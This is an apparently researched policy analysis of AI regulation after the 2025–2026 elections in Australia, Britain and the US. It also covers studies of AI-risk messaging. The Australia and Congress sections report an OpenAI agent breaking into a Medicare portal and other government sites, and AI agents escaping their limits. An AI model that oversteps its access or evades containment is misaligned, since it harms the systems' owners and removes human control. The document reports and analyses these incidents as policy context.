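Australia's plans were more advanced than Britain's when Australians voted. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister, had proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. They included testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and the government had already consulted the public on them.

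Before the election of May 3, 2025, a coalition called Australians for AI Safety asked the parties for an Australian AI safety institute and an AI act that would make guardrails compulsory. The government had committed to the institute a year earlier at an international summit in Seoul.

Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house. Days later Husic lost his place in the government because his faction of the party had withdrawn its support. Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had looked for gaps in existing law. In November the government announced a safety institute costing about A$30 million. A week later it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails.

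The government granted the campaigners' easier request but not the one that would have bound companies. A change of minister seems to have mattered more in Australia than in Britain, since Husic had been the guardrails' main defender and kept arguing for an AI act after his dismissal. Otherwise, in both countries a center-left party won a large majority, faced little pressure from voters about AI, and listened to its economic advisers.

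The Australian government returned to the idea of compulsory rules in July 2026, when no election was near and nobody in Australia yet knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI to coordinate policy (The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026)) and a set of "Australian Standards for AI". Gupta's *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (2026) described the main promises as protection for creative workers and clear rules for data centers. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) listed the framework's concerns as copyright, education, the workforce and energy. Neither account gave prominence to catastrophe or loss of control.

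### The Medicare breach

In September Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June. OpenAI said that it had not intended the breach and had learned of it in August, and that the agent had compromised no private information. The portal was one of at least four Australian government sites affected, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

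Albanese later called the direct effects minor. The incident was still politically powerful because nearly every Australian uses Medicare, and a single named company was responsible and had not told the government for weeks after finding out. Voters could also see what was wrong without understanding alignment. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking."

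On November 10 the government responded by announcing a new regulator. It could impose significant penalties on companies that broke mandatory safety obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). The rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia (Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026)). Less than a month later, Reynolds said that no single country could pass such a law, but Australia, which has less than half of Britain's population, had already proposed one.

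The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One suggests a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a company that took no reasonable steps to stop harm done by a model it developed. Several recommendations commit the government to less than the headlines implied. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendation on reporting asks ministers to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so accepting it in full obliges them only to think about such reporting. Australia already makes firms disclose some cyber intrusions within 72 hours, and the AI rules might copy this, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. They would then be very close to the imaginary law, which has a three-day deadline.

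Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when the breach happened, and Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) treated the incident as strengthening that effort. The breach also changed the purpose of the laws. In July the government was mainly promising to protect artists and manage data centers, and by November it was promising to inspect frontier models and punish developers who hid incidents. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) described the regulator as a direct response to the breach.

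### Election or incident?

In both countries, incidents explain government action on AI safety better than elections do. Labour's victory in Britain led only to half a sentence in a speech, and after Labor won in Australia, the government abandoned its own proposal. The British amendment on AI incidents and the Australian regulator both appeared within weeks of reports that AI agents had attacked government systems. But an incident cannot explain Australia's return to compulsory rules in July 2026. Anger about copyright and data centers is a likelier cause, and the organized groups behind it had no particular interest in AI risk.

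Incidents also had a larger effect in Australia, for several possible reasons. Birkland found that focusing events have more effect when the cause is clear, and Australians knew which company's agent had entered the Medicare portal. After the attack on Britain's welfare department, Burnham could say only that its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Attackers' use of AI is a reason for better cyber defenses at least as much as for rules for developers. Australia also had an unfinished set of AI standards to which ministers could add safety rules, just as Congress already had oil-spill bills pending when the Exxon Valdez ran aground. In Britain the closest available legislation was a cybersecurity bill, which shaped the amendment.

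The two governments also weighed the risk of angering the United States differently. Australia had already done so by keeping children under 16 off social media and by making platforms pay for news. Henry Fraser, a technology lawyer at Queensland University of Technology, thought the Australian government had decided that domestic concern about AI favored action whatever the United States did. British ministers stood to lose AISI's early access. The institute, which campaigners rightly regard as one of Britain's main achievements in AI safety, may therefore have made ministers more reluctant to regulate.

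Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. The two cases are also not independent, because the Australian breach added to the pressure in London. Coxon's resignation, the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown and the attacks by AI agents all came within a few months, so either government might have acted without any one of them. Both countries have parliamentary systems, and center-left parties governed both throughout. The cases don't rule out a slower effect of elections. Labour's pledge gave campaigners such as ControlAI a commitment to hold ministers to, and a different governing party might not have amended the cyber bill.

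Neither government has yet passed a law that binds frontier developers. Australia's planned law is due to begin in 2027. By then the Medicare breach will no longer be news, and the companies will have had months to argue over the details. If Downs was right that public attention fades quickly, the bill may be weaker than what the government announced.

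## What did the US midterms of November 2026 change?

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *US mid-terms* (Roberts, 2026) put their national vote lead at about 13 percentage points and their likely House total at up to 255 of 435 seats. From January 2027, Democrats will choose which AI bills get a hearing and a vote, though any law will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

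AI probably decided few of these races, whether through super PAC money or candidates' positions. The clearest votes on AI were local ones about data centers, and the industry lost them almost everywhere. In Congress, support for stricter rules on frontier AI had already grown over the summer, after a series of incidents involving AI agents. The election gave supporters of those rules more votes and control of the committees.

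### What AI groups spent and how their candidates did

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the elections, according to *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026). Groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million. These figures are approximate, since Stan reports a total of $79 million from a different tracker. By Gage's count, the industry's side started with more money in reserve but spent less on candidates.

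Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

| Group | Spending in 2026, primaries included | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
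| Leading the Future | Up to $27.9 million | Its candidates lost for the Senate in South Carolina and for House seats in Montana and North Carolina. They won in Florida's 25th district and in safe seats |
| Public First | Most of about $38 million, which also covers its allies and Guardrails Alliance | Four Democrats won. One Republican won and four lost |
| Tomorrow Together | $6.5 million | All six Republicans it opposed lost |
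| Guardrails Alliance | Part of the $38 million above | All five candidates it opposed lost: four Republicans and one Democrat |

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Public First supported candidates from both parties, hoping to make AI safeguards a cause for each. Of the Public First candidates Gage names, all four Democrats won, including Scott Wiener in a safe San Francisco seat, and four of the five Republicans lost. Leading the Future wanted lighter rules, but its competitive races also split by party. Three Republicans lost and one Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won in Florida. Excluding Leading the Future's safe seats, Democrats backed by the two networks won all five of their races, while Republicans won one of eight.

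Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, beat Scott Singer, whom Public First supported, in the only general-election race where Gage lists the two networks on opposite sides. The main exception to the party pattern is Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. He lost in a year when nearly everything favored Democrats.

A super PAC can also improve its record by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

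### Could the money have changed the results?

Tomorrow Together opposed six Republicans, and all six lost. Suppose, using odds invented for illustration, that each of their opponents had an 85% chance of winning before the group spent anything. All six opponents would then win without the group's help about 38% of the time (0.85⁶), so the result would be unremarkable. If each opponent had started with a 50% chance, all six would win without help less than 2% of the time, and the group would have a better claim to have made a difference.

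This calculation treats the six races as independent. A national swing moves all of them in the same direction, which makes a clean sweep even more likely.

The swing in 2026 was large enough to explain most of the six. Republicans had won the national House vote by almost three points in 2024, so a Democratic lead of 13 means the margin moved by more than 15 points. Four of the group's targets (Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan) were House members who had each won by less than four points in 2024. Senator Roger Marshall's race in Kansas is harder to explain this way. He had won by 11 points in 2020, when Democrats led the national House vote by about three. A ten-point swing from that year would have left him roughly level with his opponent, so even a small effect from the group's efforts might have mattered there.

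The sixth target was Jon Husted, who lost an Ohio Senate seat to the Democrat Sherrod Brown. According to White, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate. That is about ten times what Tomorrow Together spent on all six of its races. Brown's victory is better evidence that heavy spending can fail than that a smaller campaign like Tomorrow Together's can succeed.

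Experiments also suggest that the money had little effect. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, calls and mail. Such experiments compare the choices of voters randomly picked for contact with those of other voters. In general elections, the average effect on which candidate people chose was about zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and leaflets sent shortly before an election rarely change that.

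Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact months before an election could change people's minds, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would object to it. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance could argue that siding with the AI industry was such a position in 2026, but the national swing would explain the groups' results equally well.

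Those experiments also provided much less evidence about television advertising than about personal contact. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw reported in 2022 that advertising moves some votes, and more in races for Congress and state office than for president, but the effects were still small. An advertising campaign that shifts the margin by one point changes the winner only in races that would otherwise be decided by less than a point, and few races are that close when the country swings by 15 points.

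Campaign spending can influence primaries more than general elections, because all the candidates belong to the same party and many voters know little about them. The most expensive contest over AI was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and that AI safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting him. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

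Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner also supported regulation. Public First outspent its opponent but could not claim to have elected a champion. A critic of Leading the Future argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that a backlash against the attacks helped Bores come within a few thousand votes of winning. This is possible, but $19 million of favorable advertising could also have helped him.

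The midterms may have weakened AI super PACs mainly by making politicians less afraid of them. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency funds' leverage in Congress came from fear, and Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about the AI industry's groups now. According to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future had already reported no new donations in the quarter before the election. In October, even Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

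The group still has just over $20 million and says it is committed to several elections. Its next targets will probably include candidates in the 2028 primaries, where there is the least evidence that spending has no effect on results.

### Did candidates' positions on AI matter?

Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute read the result as a vote for AI regulation. In *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026), he said that Americans in both red and blue states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also partly credited the Democrats' wins to voters' anxiety about AI. Hashim, who wants strong AI laws, disagreed, writing that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

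Hashim's view fits the evidence better. If voters had been choosing candidates for their positions on AI, Republicans who favored safeguards should have done noticeably better than they did. These Republicans may have lost by less than others in similar districts, so comparing margins would be a better test than counting wins.

Democrats' advertising cannot show whether AI changed the results either. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis which found that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Brown called Husted "the face of data centers". But Democrats won nearly everywhere, so many candidates who used this message would have won without it. AI may have mattered more as part of other complaints. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests that it touched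 on the economy, corruption and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy, which did move votes.

### The data center measures

Local ballot measures put the issue to voters more directly, without party labels. Of the 41 measures on data centers, spread across 10 states, 40 went against development. Gage identifies Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, Piqua, Urbana and three other communities banned data centers outright. Four more, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 homes use. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

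A measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates opposition in a typical town. Even so, in a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell quotes, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

The reasons people gave had little to do with losing control of AI. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the speed of construction. The votes could still affect frontier AI by accident, because companies need data centers to train and run their models. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. The 40 local measures could block much less than that by themselves, so the estimate depends on governors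 and legislatures following the voters' lead.

### What happens in Congress, and when

The old Congress can pass laws until noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then dies, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the main AI bills. Members who lost their seats can still vote in the weeks after the election, known as the lame-duck session. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported before the election that some Democrats feared Republicans would use this session to push through their own AI bill.

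On January 3 the new House elects a Speaker and adopts its rules. The parties then fill the committees, which usually takes most of January, so serious hearings on AI bills are unlikely before February. By the autumn of 2027, presidential candidates will be campaigning for primaries that begin early in 2028, and members of both parties will be less willing to share credit for a law.

Congress normally finishes its annual defense bill in December, and members try to attach other measures to it because it nearly always passes. According to Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the leading House bill on frontier AI, the White House tried to use the defense bill to block state AI laws (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Safety groups could try to attach the frontier AI bill to the defense bill in 2027.

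Committees can investigate sooner than they can legislate, because a committee majority can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology chiefs would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Irwin and colleagues expect public investigations into how the companies responded to recent hacking incidents and into the White House's relationship with the industry. For the imaginary law on escaped models, one good hearing could establish how many escapes companies already know about and how long they waited to tell anyone.

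### Two bills on frontier AI

Two bills from 2026 show how far apart the proposals are. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would put duties on the developers of the most advanced models, with heavier duties for larger companies. Trahan described an updated version on December 1. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

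| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | July version: independent audits and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Update: independent evaluators working inside the largest companies | A new federal agency monitors frontier systems throughout their life and must approve advanced ones before deployment |
| Pauses | Update: the government may pause a model if its developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately | Advanced development stops until the agency has rules in place. Superintelligence is banned permanently |
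| State laws | July version: uniform national standards instead of differing state rules | The sponsors' summary contains no override of state laws |

#### Testing

An outside auditor who visits once a year depends heavily on what the company chooses to show. Evaluators permanently based inside the company could see tests as they happen, including those that go badly. The update therefore comes close to Dario Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic's support makes the measure easier to pass, though critics of the company's political spending will see it as a rule that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals.

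The Sanders-Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, relies on government permission. It would also have the agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to resist being shut down. Under the updated FRONTIER Act, a company could apparently still release a model without prior approval, but the government could order specific corrections.

Trahan's update would also require developers to report both critical safety incidents and near misses. That makes it the closest American proposal so far to the imaginary law on escaped models. Debate over its wording will probably focus on how quickly companies must report and what counts as a near miss.

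#### Pauses

The FRONTIER Act would let development continue by default until the government decides that a particular developer has failed, while the Sanders-Casar bill would stop advanced development until the government has decided how it may continue.

The second kind of pause could last a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open. A new cabinet department for AI would need to hire scarce experts and write technical rules, which companies could challenge in court. Supporters would welcome the delay because it would give safety research time to catch up. Opponents would answer that Chinese developers could keep working in the meantime. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would take effect even if other countries had not agreed.

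Its definition of superintelligence is also much broader than the usual one. According to the summary, it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could find that a model already on sale meets this definition, so the permanent ban might apply to products that millions of people use. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors would need a much tighter definition for penalties this severe.

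Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, but several current employees of AI companies supported it (Cappelletti, 2026). It is also unlikely to pass the next Congress, because many Democrats do not want a pause. It could still help the FRONTIER Act by giving nervous members a stricter bill to vote against.

#### State laws

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to replace a "patchwork of state regulations" with uniform standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,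 2026). A safety group complained at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

States have more to lose than they did in 2025. Trahan points out that Illinois now requires annual independent safety audits of frontier developers, and that California will soon certify the evaluators who work with them. She calls the state laws a blueprint, which suggests she would not want to replace them with something weaker. For safety groups, overriding these laws might be a fair trade for evaluators inside every large developer, but it would be a poor one for disclosure rules that the companies already follow in California.

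The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid this bargain by not including a clause that overrides state laws. States could then generally keep their own laws unless they conflict with the federal one. That would please state legislators, but it would give AI companies one less reason to accept the bill.

### What advocates want from the new Congress

Tomorrow Together has set aside an initial $1.1 million, about a sixth of what it spent on the midterms, to research how to talk with voters about AI and address their concerns, as part of its work on the 2028 presidential election. ABC News reported that the group announced the project as Democrats met in Denver on November 13. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, said that there might be more and worse AI incidents in the next year and that the group wanted to be ready to act. Co-founder Rob Flaherty said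 that voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the campaign, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead.

This project could help Democrats turn general dislike of AI into a program. It could also make AI more partisan, which worries groups that need Republican votes in the Senate. Some Republicans are trying to prevent that. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has distanced himself from Trump's support for the industry. In the House, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)). A caucus can't pass legislation, but it can give Republicans a way to work on AI safety without joining a Democratic campaign.

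Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee of both houses, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946. A joint committee would let a few members build expertise on a difficult subject, and it would end quarrels about which committee is in charge. But the atomic energy committee became a strong promoter of nuclear power and part of the small group that controlled nuclear policy for decades. An AI committee that relied on the companies for its technical knowledge could likewise become a promoter of AI and part of a small group that controls AI policy.

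Sanders has declared a national emergency over AI and is asking for his proposed pause and ban. The Future of Life Institute wants "strong and effective guardrails", a phrase most Democrats could support without agreeing on any specific provision. Amodei has said he will argue for strong state and federal rules. He would accept a pause only if it were global and verifiable and included China, which he thinks is unlikely.

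Democrats are divided over AI policy. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." They describe progressives who want moratoriums and worker protections, and business-friendly members who prefer to pace AI development instead of banning it. Others would start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Another group has adopted the safety organizations' demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports.

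These divisions could waste the opportunity. A Democrat who wants to ban data centers and one who wants to audit frontier models can both say they are tough on AI. But if each insists that their own proposal go first, the committees could take up neither in the spring.

### Will a strong law pass in 2027?

In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) separates AI's role in the campaign and in voters' decisions from the effect of the results on existing policy debates. The distinction is useful because the new Congress could pass a major AI law even though few people voted for one.

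Hashim made the boldest forecast the morning after the election. He suspected Congress would pass a bill stronger than the July version of the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and a narrower override of state laws. He thought defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that Democrats, with 56 Senate seats, could then find the other four votes they needed. He also expected AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president.

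Smith (2026) was more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Smith thinks the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The patchwork could continue under a federal standard that sets only minimum requirements, or that limits state rules on only a few subjects. Investors evidently expected some change, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. But they seem to have been worried mainly about data centers, so the fall is weak evidence about the chances of a frontier safety law.

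The history of social media supports the pessimists. As Casey Newton points out, years of hearings produced no meaningful law, and Congress is about to hold a great many more. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, that ChatGPT had also made regulation seem possible for about six months. He thinks there is an opening again, but that where it leads is "very much up for grabs".

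In the same discussion, Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, said that nearly every politician can now claim to be against AI in some way, and that it is unclear which measures voters would notice. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, doubts that Congress will act against AI companies, because they fund politicians and help to write the rules. The super PACs' poor results weaken his point about funding more than his point about rule-writing, because companies will still know more about their models than committee staff do.

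AI differs from social media in two ways that make a law on frontier AI more likely than Newton's comparison suggests, provided that the law stays narrow. Congress never agreed on what a safe social network would be, whereas several AI bills already share core provisions on independent evaluation and incident reporting. Some leaders of AI companies are also asking for rules.

#### The president's veto

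Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the 56 Democrats in the Senate would need 11 Republicans to join them, and the 255 Democrats in the House would need 35. Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten regular vetoes. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only his veto of the annual defense bill.

Eleven Republican senators could conceivably support federal AI rules, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a Republican bill. But many governors and legislators in both parties disliked that ban. Republican senators would find it much harder to vote for new federal rules over the objections of a Republican president.

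A bill is therefore more likely to become law with Trump's signature. Cappelletti described him in September as resisting calls for greater oversight. Hashim concedes that nothing is certain with Trump, but thinks his dislike of losing, together with softer opposition from the companies, could persuade him to sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Trump would probably want the bill to override state laws in return, because his administration has repeatedly tried to do that. Democrats would then have to decide whether to accept those terms or save the issue for the 2028 campaign.

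Hashim's forecast of a law within a few months looks too optimistic. Committees will barely have started work by February, the party has no agreed plan, and Congress tends to pass its most important laws later in its two-year term. A narrower law attached to the defense bill in December 2027 seems more plausible. Approval of models before release is the least likely part of his forecast, since even Trahan's updated bill apparently leaves it out.

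### How much of the shift came from the summer's incidents?

Much of the movement in Congress came before the election. Trahan and Obernolte had published a draft by June 4 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill already included audits and incident reporting. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for it to include language on containing models. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The Sanders-Casar bill followed in September, two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

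Republicans also responded to AI risk while they still controlled Congress. In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin reported in the same week that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". Guthrie took this position before Democrats won a majority, but he may have been responding to polls that predicted one.

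The contents of the FRONTIER Act also suggest that incidents mattered. Lawmakers would be likely to add provisions for reporting near misses and for letting the government pause models after AI agents had escaped their limits. Trahan attributes the changes to months of feedback and to rapidly changing risks. She names one of these risks, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

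That concern grew for a reason unrelated to the vote. Two days after the election, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic's own development work. It found that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research now caused most of the acceleration. Irwin and colleagues described unusually strong alarm among safety researchers. Any comparison of Congress in October and December will therefore reflect the effects of both the study and the election.

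The incidents probably explain most of the change in the bills' contents, and the election most of the change in their chances of passing. Democrats would still have run against data centers and high electricity bills without the incidents, but they would have had less reason to write rules about containment. Without the election, Trahan's update would have gone to a Republican committee chair who liked the idea of a kill switch, and then to party leaders in no hurry to regulate. If another serious incident happened in the spring of 2027, Congress would already have finished drafts and committee chairs willing to take them up, which was not true when the agents got loose in the summer of 2026.

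## Which messages and messengers bring in people who are not specialists?

In message tests, people are generally more willing to act on job losses, harm to children or environmental damage than on human extinction. Some advocates therefore think campaigns on AI risk should start with harms people can already see and raise catastrophe later. Others would still start with extinction, because it is the reason they are campaigning and because someone who joins because of their electricity bill may not care about a law on escaped AI models.

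The tests suggest that messages about everyday harms work better for getting people's attention, but there is much less evidence about whether people who join for those reasons go on to support rules for frontier AI.

### The argument for everyday harms

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People tend to dismiss reminders of death and hold more tightly to what they already believe. They also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. Finally, they pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives, so a parent can more easily imagine a child becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

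The researchers took these theories from work on other subjects and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and, they believe, changed public opinion. They respond that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If real events make a catastrophe easier to imagine, the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine.

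### Which messages people choose

On October 20–21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message scored well if people chose it as the most likely more often than as the least likely.

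Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent of any theme. Weapons came in the middle, and existential risk came last. The researchers describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their own breakdown it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method forces people to choose, so it avoids the inflated ratings that make some AI polls misleading. But it only ranks the 18 messages against one another and doesn't show how many of them, if any, would move people to act.

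Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. One badly written message could have lowered the extinction theme's score in the same way.

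People were also predicting their own behavior, and the researchers' focus groups suggest that the prediction about jobs may be wrong. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

AI risk includes misuse as well as loss of control, so a campaign can warn about AI helping someone build a weapon without mentioning extinction. This theme did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, but the researchers think worries about global security at the time probably raised its score.

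A separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries identified the groups that might be easiest to mobilize. One group, labelled "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are heavy AI users who worry about their own jobs and protest more than average. Another, the "World Guardians", are older and better off, vote regularly and sign petitions. The World Guardians also lean socially progressive, so a US campaign that started with the easiest recruits could end up looking like a Democratic one.

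### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

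Participants were randomly assigned to see five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

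The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with the control group. The researchers tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted the p-values to make chance results less likely to look real. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
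| The same (1–5) | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same (1–5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same (1–10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
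| The same (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Of the seven effects on immediate harms, only one was negative, and it did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, treats this as an example of a general rule that one worry about AI tends to add to another. That seems right about individuals, at least in the few minutes after they read five headlines. Institutions are different, because a committee can't use the same meeting time for both extinction and biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against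 distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

These experiments answer an objection to extinction warnings, but they don't show that the warnings recruit anyone. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition, but the result isn't in the main article.

### From opinion to action

Much of the message research published in 2026 measures people's opinions, which don't show whether they would take action such as contacting a lawmaker. *UK Compass* combined a survey of 2,774 British adults with real-time testing of five policy messages. The Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely US voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements and published the results as *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026).

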